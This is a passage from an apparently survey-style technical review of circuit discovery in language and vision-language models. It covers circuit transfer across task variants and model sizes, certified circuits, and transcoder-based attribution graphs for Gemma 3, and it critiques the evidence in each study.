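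The studies also give different weight to structure, but in both it is a poor guide to whether two circuits are the same mechanism. No particular level of overlap separates one mechanism from two. Among the 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.45 when neither circuit transferred, 0.55 when one did and 0.54 when both did. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from different bands performed the same function with an average overlap of only 0.37.

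The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may contain the other's, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. The copying experiment produced a similar asymmetry with no sign of separate mechanisms. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

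Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, but one variant may need more edges than another. So the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms within a task is the seven pairs that failed in both directions.

### How many circuits can fit one behaviour

A model may also support several valid circuits for the same inputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

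The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. On average, each subnetwork's neurons could be read as logic gates in 536 ways consistent with their activity. This gave more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the smallest circuit did not leave a single explanation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

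Such networks are far simpler than a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could shrink at larger scales. But Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two subgraphs of a language model that overlapped by only 4.1% and both completed the Mary-and-John sentences perfectly. Any circuit that works may be enough for someone who wants to predict or control a behaviour, but someone who wants to know which steps the model actually takes has to choose between accounts that fit equally well.

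The same circuit can also appear for several tasks. In Gemma 2 models, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 between any two tasks under one attribution method. The circuits for Boolean logic and for the Mary-and-John sentences were identical. Neuron-level circuits overlapped by at most 0.12. A model can hardly use the same procedure for logic and for names, so either the shared heads and blocks do different things in the two tasks, or the units are too coarse to show the difference.

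### What a head does outside the task

A single attention head can serve unrelated purposes. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built a tool for viewing a head's activity across a broad sample of text, and applied it to the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified one early head as part of the mechanism that tracks how long a line of text is. The broader sample showed that the same head also links the pieces of long words that have been split into tokens, and that in a year such as 1776, which the model receives as the tokens 1 and 776, it attends from the second token to the first.

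When the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Attention patterns and feature-level analysis had both suggested that it handled all years from 1000 to 1999.

Another head had been studied for its role in choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues think it has one broader function, copying content that the model has marked as relevant, but they are not fully convinced. A circuit study that used only multiple-choice questions would have described this head too narrowly, just as a study limited to line lengths would have missed most of what the first head does. Similarly, any head that appears in both the text and the picture circuit of a VLM may do the same job in both or a different job in each.

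### Grouping the examples, or demanding stability

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before searching for circuits. They calculate how much each edge contributes to the answer on each example, group examples with similar patterns, and then run an ordinary circuit search on each group. When the dataset mixed different tasks, every group contained examples from only one task. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, 87 to 100% of the examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random grouping.

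The circuits found from these groups were less convincing. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of the seven pairs, and random groups produced such a boundary in two. For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, sorting was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to set the number of groups within a task themselves, because their automatic criterion split these datasets too finely. The method can suggest where two mechanisms might be, but it is most reliable where a transfer test already shows a clear difference.

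Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different weakness, which is that adding or removing a few examples can change the circuit. For image classifiers, they delete each example with a probability of 0.6, run the circuit search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if the results show, with 99.9% confidence, that the search would select it more than 95% of the time. For a deletion probability p and a threshold τ, the selection is then guaranteed to survive r changes to the dataset, where

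r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one image. Larger datasets allow stronger guarantees.

In the image classifier ResNet-101, the certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, while ordinary circuits peaked at 83% accuracy with 70% of the components. The method also removed some neurons that plausibly, but wrongly, seemed to belong in a circuit. In the circuit for digital watches, many of the discarded neurons responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches.

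The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that the circuits explain the network. On a set of very difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network scored 7%, so the circuits cannot faithfully describe how the network processes those photographs. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit could score well just by being biased towards answering "crocodile".

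Stability also does not imply a single mechanism. If half the examples involved arithmetic and half involved entity binding, the circuit for the mixture could easily stay the same when one example was removed, because many of both kinds would remain. Anani and colleagues expect their method to extend to multimodal models but have not tested it on them.

### When a variant changes every pixel

It is hard to know in advance whether two variants of an image task need the same procedure, because the size of the change to the input is a poor guide. Asking about the eighth box instead of the first changes only one letter of the question but may require a different procedure. Moving a camera slightly to the left can change every pixel of a photograph, and with them all the visual tokens, without changing the correct answer. Counting trees in a photograph and in a cartoon might need the same procedure,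 as common and rare words do, or different ones. Comparing the structure of the two circuits would not settle this. The circuit found on photographs would have to be run on cartoons, and the circuit found on cartoons on photographs.

Researchers also need to control what differs between the images. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for edge-level circuits in the image classifier ViT-B and in OpenCLIP, which matches images with text. Because an object covers many patches, they removed the whole object and used an image-editing model to fill the gap with plausible background. With the same technique, a researcher could replace the scenery behind the trees to test whether a VLM's counting circuit depends on it, or move the trees within the same scene.

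The closest evidence on VLMs themselves comes from *Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues extracted separate circuits for four sets of visual questions in five models from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3 families. A circuit might match the full model on ordinary inputs but react differently when the picture changes, so during the search they replaced some or all of the visual tokens with those of another image, or with averages. They favoured circuits whose answers still matched the full model's on the altered input.

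Across tasks and models, the attention heads that the circuits kept at the question's positions were in earlier layers than those they kept at the final position. The exchange of information among the visual tokens and the amount of computation kept both varied with the task and the model. Under the looser of two accuracy requirements, circuits for POPE (questions about whether an object is in the picture) kept 4.1 to 13.6% of the language model's computation, while circuits for AI2D (questions about diagrams) kept 32.8 to 42.2%.

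These comparisons are between the structures of circuits for different tasks, so they cannot show whether a circuit would work on another variant of the same task. Shijo and colleagues repeated each search with three random seeds and obtained circuits of similar size and fidelity, but the Pythia experiments show that such circuits can still contain different edges. Some of the question sets are also broad. GQA, for instance, includes questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them, so the single circuit found for it in each model could combine several mechanisms, as the circuit for arithmetic and boxes did.

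## Carrying a circuit from a small model to a larger one

Rai, Geva and Yao changed the prompt but not the model. Other researchers have studied the same task in models of different sizes. They do this because finding a circuit takes far less compute in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 billion, and the small model's circuit would be more useful if it also described the large model.

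A circuit could carry over in two senses. Matching components might perform the task in both models, or both models might follow the same steps with different components. Researchers may be unable to check for either, since a method that is easy to run on the small model may be impractical on the large one.

### The same steps with different heads

The best-known evidence comes from text models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. They examined the Mary-and-John sentences most closely. In the 160-million-parameter model, induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before, and S-inhibition heads use this to make later heads attend less to that name. Name-mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression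 heads lower the score of the repeated name.

For each step, the researchers ablated the expected heads and compared the effect with that of ablating every component that could influence the step. In all models with at least 160 million parameters, the expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and the heads that produce the answer accounted for more than 70%. The steps therefore persisted across a 17-fold range of model sizes.

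The heads themselves were less constant. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion, yet the model continued to perform the task. The larger models also used duplicate-token heads, which the smallest circuit lacked. Circuit size tended to increase with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. But *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that 3 to 11 heads were enough to continue a repeated sequence in models from 124 million to about 1 billion parameters, with no upward trend.

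Pythia models share one architecture and one training set, and the tasks were easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues think results could differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms. But *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found a consistent pattern in nine models on ten tasks that involve tracking which things belong together, such as Ann and pie. The models combined three ways of retrieving the answer: by its position, by the word paired with it, and by a direct pointer.

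A head's position in one model is a poor guide to its counterpart's position in another. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, ablated heads one at a time on the Mary-and-John task. The most important head was in the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B but in the first layer of the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions. In Pythia, it stayed between the middle and two thirds of the way through the network. Ablating a first-layer head can disrupt everything after it, so the Qwen result may be less specific to this task than it seems. Even so, looking at the same relative depth as in the smallest Qwen model would not have found the most important head in the larger ones.

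### Learning which components correspond

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to learn the correspondence instead. They treated each attention head and each MLP block as one component, which gives 528 components in the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and 700 in the 3-billion-parameter one. Attribution patching on the small model gives a list s of 528 importance scores for a task. A matrix W, with 528 rows and 700 columns, converts this list into a predicted score for every component of the large model:

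ŝ = sW

Each entry of W sets how much the importance of one small-model component counts towards one large-model component.

Training W requires no known circuit in the large model, because the researchers can test each prediction by intervening. They convert the predicted scores into weights m between 0 and 1, one for each component. They run the large model on a normal prompt and save its states, then run it on a corrupted version of the prompt. During the second run, the output of component j becomes

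m(j) · normal output + (1 − m(j)) · corrupted output

A component with a weight of 0.9 gets nine tenths of its normal output back. If the high weights are on the right components, the model should answer as it did on the normal prompt. The training loss is

difference between the two runs' output probabilities + λ · average of m

The second term penalises large circuits. Without it, W could set every weight to 1 and restore the whole model. Both terms change smoothly with W, so ordinary gradient descent can train W.

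The six tasks were the Mary-and-John sentences, addition, subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard sets of multiple-choice school science questions. To test transfer to an unseen task, Shao and colleagues trained W on five tasks and then applied it to the small model's scores for the sixth.

### Scoring a ranking instead of one circuit

The predicted scores rank the large model's components, and a researcher can cut that ranking anywhere to get a circuit of a chosen size. Mueller and colleagues designed a measure for this situation, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size:

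CPR = ∫ f(C(k)) dk, for k from 0 to 1

Here C(k) is the circuit that keeps the top-ranked fraction k of the model, and f is its faithfulness. In practice, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten values of k, from 0.1% to 100%, and joins the points with straight lines.

A ranking that puts the important components first can score about 1, or more if some circuits outperform the full model. A useless ranking still scores about 0.25, because the full model always has a faithfulness of 1. For example, faithfulness might be 0 for every circuit up to half the model and then rise in a straight line to 1 for the full model. The region under the curve is then a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 1, so its area is 0.25.

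An untrained, random W scored exactly that on all six tasks. Attribution patching applied directly to the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.38, and transfer to unseen tasks averaged 0.44:

| Task | Direct attribution on the 3B model | Transfer from the 1B model, task unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Colour questions | 0.47 | 0.48 |
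| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The results depended on the learned correspondence. Shuffling the columns of a trained W reduced every score to 0.30 or less, and matching components by relative depth instead gave 0.25 on every task. Shuffling the small model's scores had nearly as large an effect, although the score on the easy science questions was still 0.40.

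### When the transferred circuit beats the direct one

In the table, circuits predicted from another model are more faithful overall than circuits found in the model itself by direct attribution. This advantage comes from addition and subtraction, where direct attribution did no better than a random ranking. Without those two tasks, direct attribution leads by 0.44 to 0.41.

The arithmetic tasks were also the least "unseen". Subtraction supplied 17,400 of the 30,880 training examples when addition was the test task, and addition supplied 34,400 of 47,880 when subtraction was the test task. Three of the remaining tasks share a multiple-choice format. Only the Mary-and-John sentences had no similar task in training, and transfer to them scored 0.31, not far above chance.

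Shao and colleagues suggest that attribution works better on small models, so the 1-billion-parameter model provides a cleaner signal. Their results on larger models count against this, since direct attribution averaged 0.73 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, almost twice its score on the 3-billion-parameter one.

A more likely explanation is that the direct method is a weak standard, even though the paper calls it an upper bound. Attribution patching estimates each component's effect separately, whereas training W tests whole combinations of components on the large model. When the researchers instead trained W to reproduce the large model's attribution scores, transfer to unseen tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.31. Stronger direct methods also exist. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, attribution to edges scored between 0.98 and 2.08 on Llama-3.1 8B, while attribution to neurons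 scored between 0.26 and 0.42 on every task but one.

The result shows that optimising a circuit on the large model can beat a rough estimate, but it is less clear how much the small model contributed. A stricter control would train W from scratch on meaningless source scores. If that version did nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from training on the large model.

### Larger gaps and other model families

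The advantage disappeared in the other pairs of models. These are the averages over tasks for the same attribution method:

| Small model → large model | Direct | Transfer, task unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |

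Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer becomes harder as the gap in size grows. Within Llama-3, however, transfer from the 1-billion-parameter model scored about the same on both targets, while the direct score changed. Transfer from 3 to 8 billion parameters scored lower than transfer from 1 to 8 billion, even though the gap was smaller.

Transfer fails more clearly in Qwen-2.5, where scores are barely above chance. The paper reports transfer as a percentage of the direct score, which makes the result look better than it is. On the colour questions, transfer from the 0.5- to the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered 27.8% of the direct score, but a random ranking would have recovered 23%.

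Transfer between GPT-2 models did no better on the one task that suits them. Mueller and colleagues report that the smallest GPT-2 completes 92% of the Mary-and-John sentences correctly but gets at most 10% right on any other task. Direct attribution on the larger GPT-2 models scored 1.30 to 1.42 on these sentences, while transfer to an unseen task scored 0.25 for all three pairs of models.

The evidence that components correspond across model sizes is therefore limited to a few Llama-3 results. There is considerably stronger evidence that models of different sizes follow the same steps, at least for simple text tasks.

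### Above 8 billion parameters

Shao and colleagues note that most direct circuit discovery has used models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. One reason is the time and memory it requires. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week to run, which excluded exact patching of every edge on the larger models in their benchmark. A method that trains a mask over the edges ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor. Attribution patching needs much less time and memory.

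Training the transfer matrix W requires running the large model on tens of thousands of prompts, so it is worthwhile only if researchers reuse W for many tasks. So far, W predicts only attention heads and MLP blocks, for which direct attribution already takes little compute.

An early study showed that some methods could work on a much larger model. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues investigated how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter text model, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023). They calculated every component's direct contribution to the output at once and found that 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks) supplied 80% of the positive contributions. Patching those 45 together restored most of the model's accuracy.

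Explaining what the components did was harder. The most interesting components were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. The researchers reduced each head's matching process to three dimensions without loss and proposed that it picks out the "Nth item in a list". This description held when they changed the punctuation, but when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Most of the circuit leading up to these heads also remained unknown.

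On the standard version of the test, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla models picked the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, which is chance, compared with 68% for the largest model. A circuit from a smaller model could not have helped, because a behaviour that appears only in large models has to be studied in those models.

More recent work has studied larger models by testing steps of an algorithm rather than listing every component. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), models read short stories in which two characters fill containers with different drinks, then had to say what one character believed a container held. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, the researchers replaced the state at the last token with the state from another story. When they did this in layers 34 to 52, the model named the drink in the original story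 that matched the position of the other story's answer, even though that drink was neither story's answer. After layer 56, the replacement made the model give the other story's answer. The model had apparently identified the answer's position before it retrieved the word. Prakash and colleagues also ran the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B and the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

A VLM can use a similar two-stage process. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter in the panel with a given shape, such as the star. They then replaced the last token's state with its state from a run on a different strip and question. When they did this in layers 23 to 29, the model gave the letter in its own picture at the location the other run had selected. From layer 30 on, it gave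 the other run's letter.

The researchers traced the location signal back to the word "star" in the question, where 16 "binding" heads match the requested shape to a panel. Patching only those heads moved the answer to the other location in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. Another 16 "relay" heads carry the location to the last token, and "gaze" heads then read the letter from the picture.

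Gandikota and colleagues found all three types of head in versions of the model from 2 to 32 billion parameters. This is the strongest multimodal result above 8 billion parameters, and it supports the idea that the models share an algorithm. The researchers searched for the heads again in each model, so the result doesn't provide a list of heads that transfers between models. Narrowing the question helped make the search feasible. Testing each of the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,152 heads at a single word on 200 pairs of inputs takes 230,400 patched runs. Testing them at every visual token would multiply that by the number of tokens.

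Coarser experiments on VLMs also give similar results at different sizes. Salazar and colleagues repeated their patching on Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B and found that tasks that drew mainly on visual tokens in one model did so in the other, as did those that drew mainly on text tokens. In one task, the share of answers that followed the text rose from 79.5% to 100%. Shanbhag and colleagues obtained closely matching results from a 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma and a 10-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2. These tests move whole groups of tokens, so the results could match even if different components produced them at each size. Finer analysis has been limited to smaller models. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which follows individual features, covers only the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and leaves models of 27 billion parameters or more to future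 work.

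## Tracing one answer through Gemma 3

Most of the experiments on larger VLMs followed attention heads or whole groups of tokens. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues tried to give a more detailed account by identifying the concepts that a model computes on the way to an answer and showing how each one leads to the next. They studied the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 using a method that Anthropic had developed for text. The method graphs the computation behind one answer to one prompt, so a graph for a picture of Mars may not describe how the model recognises planets in general.

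### Replacing the MLP blocks

The researchers first trained a transcoder for each of Gemma 3's 34 MLP blocks. A transcoder receives the same input x as the block and learns to imitate its output, but it does so through a very large set of features, of which only a few are active at once:

z = the 48 largest values of ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

output = W_dec · z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training adjusts the W's and b's. Each transcoder had 163,840 features, or about 5.6 million across the model. Every feature has an encoder vector, which is the direction in the residual stream that activates it, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the residual stream when active. Researchers can follow a feature's effect through the block because a transcoder replaces a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only rewrites a state as features.

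The training set combined 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned photographs and 72,000 examples of questions about images. Transcoders trained on this mixture explained more of the MLP output than transcoders trained only on text, most noticeably in the middle layers. However, the researchers scored each version on the kind of data it was trained on, which weakens the comparison.

Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoders gives a *replacement model* that only approximates Gemma 3. Whatever the transcoders miss goes into the graph as error nodes, which contribute to later features but have no interpretation.

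### Adding up the contributions

To draw the graph, the researchers run the prompt once and then freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they took. With those fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is. The weight w is

w(s→t) = d(s)ᵀ · J · e(t)

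Here d(s) is the source's decoder vector, e(t) is the target's encoder vector, and J is a matrix describing how the frozen layers between them carry a change from one to the other. The weight is large when the source's output arrives in the direction that activates the target. The total input to the target, before the ReLU, is the sum of these contributions:

h(t) = Σ A(s→t), over all sources s

Suppose a "Mars" feature has only two incoming edges. One comes from a "planet" feature with an activity of 3.0 and has a weight of 0.5. The other comes from a "reddish surface" feature with an activity of 2.0 and has a weight of 0.4. The contributions are 1.5 and 0.8, so the "Mars" feature receives a total input of 2.3. If a researcher switched off the "planet" feature, the graph would predict a drop to 0.8. This prediction holds only if the attention patterns stay the same, and they may change in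 the real model.

A picture makes these graphs very large. Each of its 256 visual tokens can have 48 active features in each of 34 layers, so the picture alone can involve about 418,000. The researchers kept at most the 7,500 most influential features and then pruned further, which usually left fewer than 2,000.

Freezing attention has its own drawback, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe for text in *Circuit Tracing*. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the correct option but omitted the step that identified 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention.

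The same gap is likely to matter more for questions about pictures. If a photograph contains a cat, a mat and a lamp, the question determines which object the model should report. Gandikota and colleagues found that attention heads make this kind of selection in Qwen3-VL. An attribution graph would show the result as an edge from the picture to the answer, but would omit the selection itself.

### Naming the features

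A feature starts out as a number, and researchers usually work out what it stands for by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly. In text, these examples are words in context, and a paragraph may supply hundreds of useful ones. But Yang and colleagues found that all 256 tokens from one picture might explain no more about a feature than a single text token.

Visual tokens are also hard to match to parts of the picture, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. The researchers estimated the match by combining the attention weights of the encoder's last few layers into a heat map for each token, but the maps sometimes highlighted no relevant region. Adding pictures related to the prompt was more useful. For example, 30 extra photographs of sea otters made the features in a graph about a sea otter considerably easier to name.

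Finally, people grouped features with similar meanings or effects into single nodes, and added up the contributions between the groups. The reported costs are as follows, with the H100 being an Nvidia processor for data centres:

| Step | When it is needed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the transcoders | Once per model | About 60 hours on eight H100s |
| Making heat maps for 28,000 images | Once per image set | About 2 hours on one H100, and 2 terabytes of storage |
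| Computing a graph | For every prompt | 20 minutes on one H100 |
| Collecting examples for about 1,000 features | For every graph | 20 H100-hours |
| Grouping the features | For every graph | Manual work, with no time given |

Training the transcoders took 480 processor-hours, but other researchers can reuse them. Interpretation has to be repeated, and it takes about 60 times as much computing as drawing the graph, even before anyone starts grouping features. The researchers kept the computing from growing further by collecting examples only for features that appeared in a graph.

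### Swapping Mars for Earth

The clearest causal test used the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars and then with a picture of Earth. The researchers traced both answers and identified groups of visual features for each planet. Then, with the Mars picture, they suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers and activated the Earth features from the other trace. The later features and the answer changed to match Earth.

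Each edit is a form of steering. To move a feature from its current activity z to a chosen value v, the researchers add (v − z) times the feature's decoder vector to the residual stream. For example, setting a Mars feature with an activity of 3.0 to zero means subtracting 3.0 times its decoder vector.

The result supports the labels on those features, since activating supposed Earth features produced an Earth answer. It is less informative about the circuit, because suppressing the Mars features and activating the Earth features in the same run doesn't establish whether the Mars features were necessary, or whether the Earth features would have been enough without the suppression. The paper also gives no success rate over other pictures and no comparison with random features activated at the same strength. Activating the Earth features strongly enough might produce "Earth" even if Gemma 3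 normally reached that answer by other routes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) carried out a similar swap with more checks in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph had one path from Dallas to Texas and another from "capital" to a group of "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The two paths met at "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features weakened but the Texas features hardly changed. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

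These tests could have contradicted the graph in more ways, because the graph predicted which features should stay the same as well as which should change. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects. Most importantly, they ran the interventions in Claude itself, whereas Yang and colleagues ran all theirs in the replacement model. The Mars swap could be repeated in the unmodified Gemma 3, because the decoder vectors are directions in its own residual stream.

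### Space shuttles and sea otters

The other findings about Gemma 3 are interpretations of graphs, with no intervention described in detail. In the Mars graph, features for planets activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither. Yang and colleagues regard this as a visual association that the model makes independently of meaning in language.

The graph does support an association between planet features and spacecraft features in the replacement model, but it doesn't show where that association came from. Gemma 3 learned from text and images together, and captions that mention Mars and spacecraft in the same sentence could have produced the same link. It is also unclear whether the association affects the answer. Suppressing the space-shuttle features and checking whether "Mars" became less likely would have tested that.

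The sea otter graph is slightly better evidence for a visual similarity. "Sea otter" takes two tokens, so the researchers traced "sea" and "otter" separately. A feature for sea lions was active in both graphs. In the first, the word "sea" had not yet appeared in the prompt, so the shared word can't explain why the feature was active. But sea lions and sea otters live in similar places, and the graph contained a feature for the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live. Knowledge about their shared habitat could connect the two animals as well as their appearance could.

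### The missing sixth finger

Given a picture of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", the model wrongly answered 5. It scored 6 no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The graph for this answer shows a path from the image to a feature that combined the appearance of a hand with the number five, and from that feature to the answer. The model seemed to recognise a hand and report the usual number of fingers without counting them.

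It is less certain why the model failed to count. In another graph, for a picture of an unfinished addition, the researchers had found features that respond to groups of three objects, so the language model can represent at least some visual counts. They found no feature for six, or for six objects, in the finger graph, so they suspected that the vision encoder had not passed on the number of fingers.

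A missing feature has at least three other possible explanations. The transcoders may never have learned a feature for six objects, in which case the information would be hidden in an error node. The feature may have existed but fallen below the pruning threshold. Or other features may have suppressed it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that attribution graphs normally include only active features, so a suppressed feature doesn't appear.

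The paper leans towards more than one of these accounts. Its main text describes the features for "6" as suppressed to the level of other numbers, while its appendix reports finding no such features in the graph and favours the encoder explanation. The graph can't be used to choose between them, because it starts from the 256 vectors the encoder has already produced. A direct test would compare those vectors for two pictures that differ only in whether the hand has a sixth finger. If a simple decoder could reliably tell the two apart across many such pairs, the information would have reached the language model, and the error would arise after that point.

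The addition graph is similarly ambiguous. The picture showed a sum such as 1 + 2, and the middle layers contained visual features for the numeral 3. The model may have calculated partly in visual terms, but it could equally have found the answer elsewhere and used these features to represent it. Yang and colleagues list this ambiguity among their method's limitations. They also found a separate group of features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers, which might have done the calculation.

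### Where pictures and words meet

Across the graphs, features that combined visual and semantic content first appeared around layer 20 of 34. In earlier layers, most features responded either to images or to text. In the Mars graph, a general visual feature for planets led to more specific ones and finally to a feature that responded both to the word "Mars" and to pictures of the planet. This feature had the largest effect on the answer. The pattern agrees with Nikankin and colleagues, who found that visual tokens come to resemble the matching words only in later layers.

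In at least one exception, the addition graph, the image activated a feature for numbers from 0 to 5 in the lower layers, so the researchers suggested that simple content might join up earlier.

The boundary at layer 20 may also depend on how well the method works at different depths. In early layers, many more transcoder features went unused during training, and the researchers could not find a good way to identify the colours, patterns and other simple properties they expected those layers to represent. If they could not name most early features, they could easily have missed some that combined images and words. The estimate also comes from people's judgements on a few prompts. Counting joint features in each layer, over a large and varied set of images, would better support a claim about the whole model.

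### How much of the model the graph covers

Yang and colleagues don't report how often the replacement model gives the same answers as Gemma 3. Ameisen and colleagues measured this for an 18-layer language model. Their largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

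Adding back the transcoders' errors can make the two models give the same output on a particular prompt, but they may still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes inside both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew with every further layer. This is a particular concern for the Mars swap, because a change in the middle layers had to pass through the rest of the replacement model before it reached the answer.

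The type of transcoder also matters. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the output of every later MLP block, while Yang and colleagues used the simpler per-layer kind. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two in the 18-layer text model, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The share of influence on the answer that could be traced through features back to the prompt, rather than to an error node, was 61% with cross-layer transcoders and 37% with per-layer ones.

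In one text prompt, per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The Gemma 3 graphs had a similar problem, with many near-duplicate visual features active at once. Cross-layer transcoders might merge some of these duplicates, but they could also hide real steps. In the Copenhagen example, the cross-layer graph did not show that features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer. Merging across layers also wouldn't remove duplicates that arise because neighbouring visual tokens cover the same patch of fur.

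Even with better transcoders and more staff at Anthropic, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of the mechanism. The cases they published came from that quarter. Yang and colleagues don't give a success rate, and they acknowledge that the manual work involved makes quantitative evaluation difficult. They have only a few graphs from one VLM, too few to estimate reliably how often the method would explain an answer about a new picture. They also suspect that Gemma 3 is an awkward choice because its visual tokens can attend to one another in both directions.

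### Circuits inside the vision encoder

These graphs leave out the encoder, which is also a transformer that researchers can search for circuits. Żukowska and colleagues, who made matched pairs by painting objects out of pictures, searched ViT-B and OpenCLIP for the edges needed to recognise one class of object, such as zebras. They adapted ACDC, the edge-by-edge search from the Pythia experiments, and measured how removing each edge changed the score for the correct class.

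To make the search manageable, they treated all the attention heads in a layer as receiving the same input, which divided the number of possible edges by roughly the number of heads. In ViT-B, the resulting circuits recognised their class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the edges. The best gradient-based method needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Faster estimates that work acceptably in text models may be a poor choice for vision encoders. However, the exact method has to test each edge at least once, which takes a lot of compute in larger networks.

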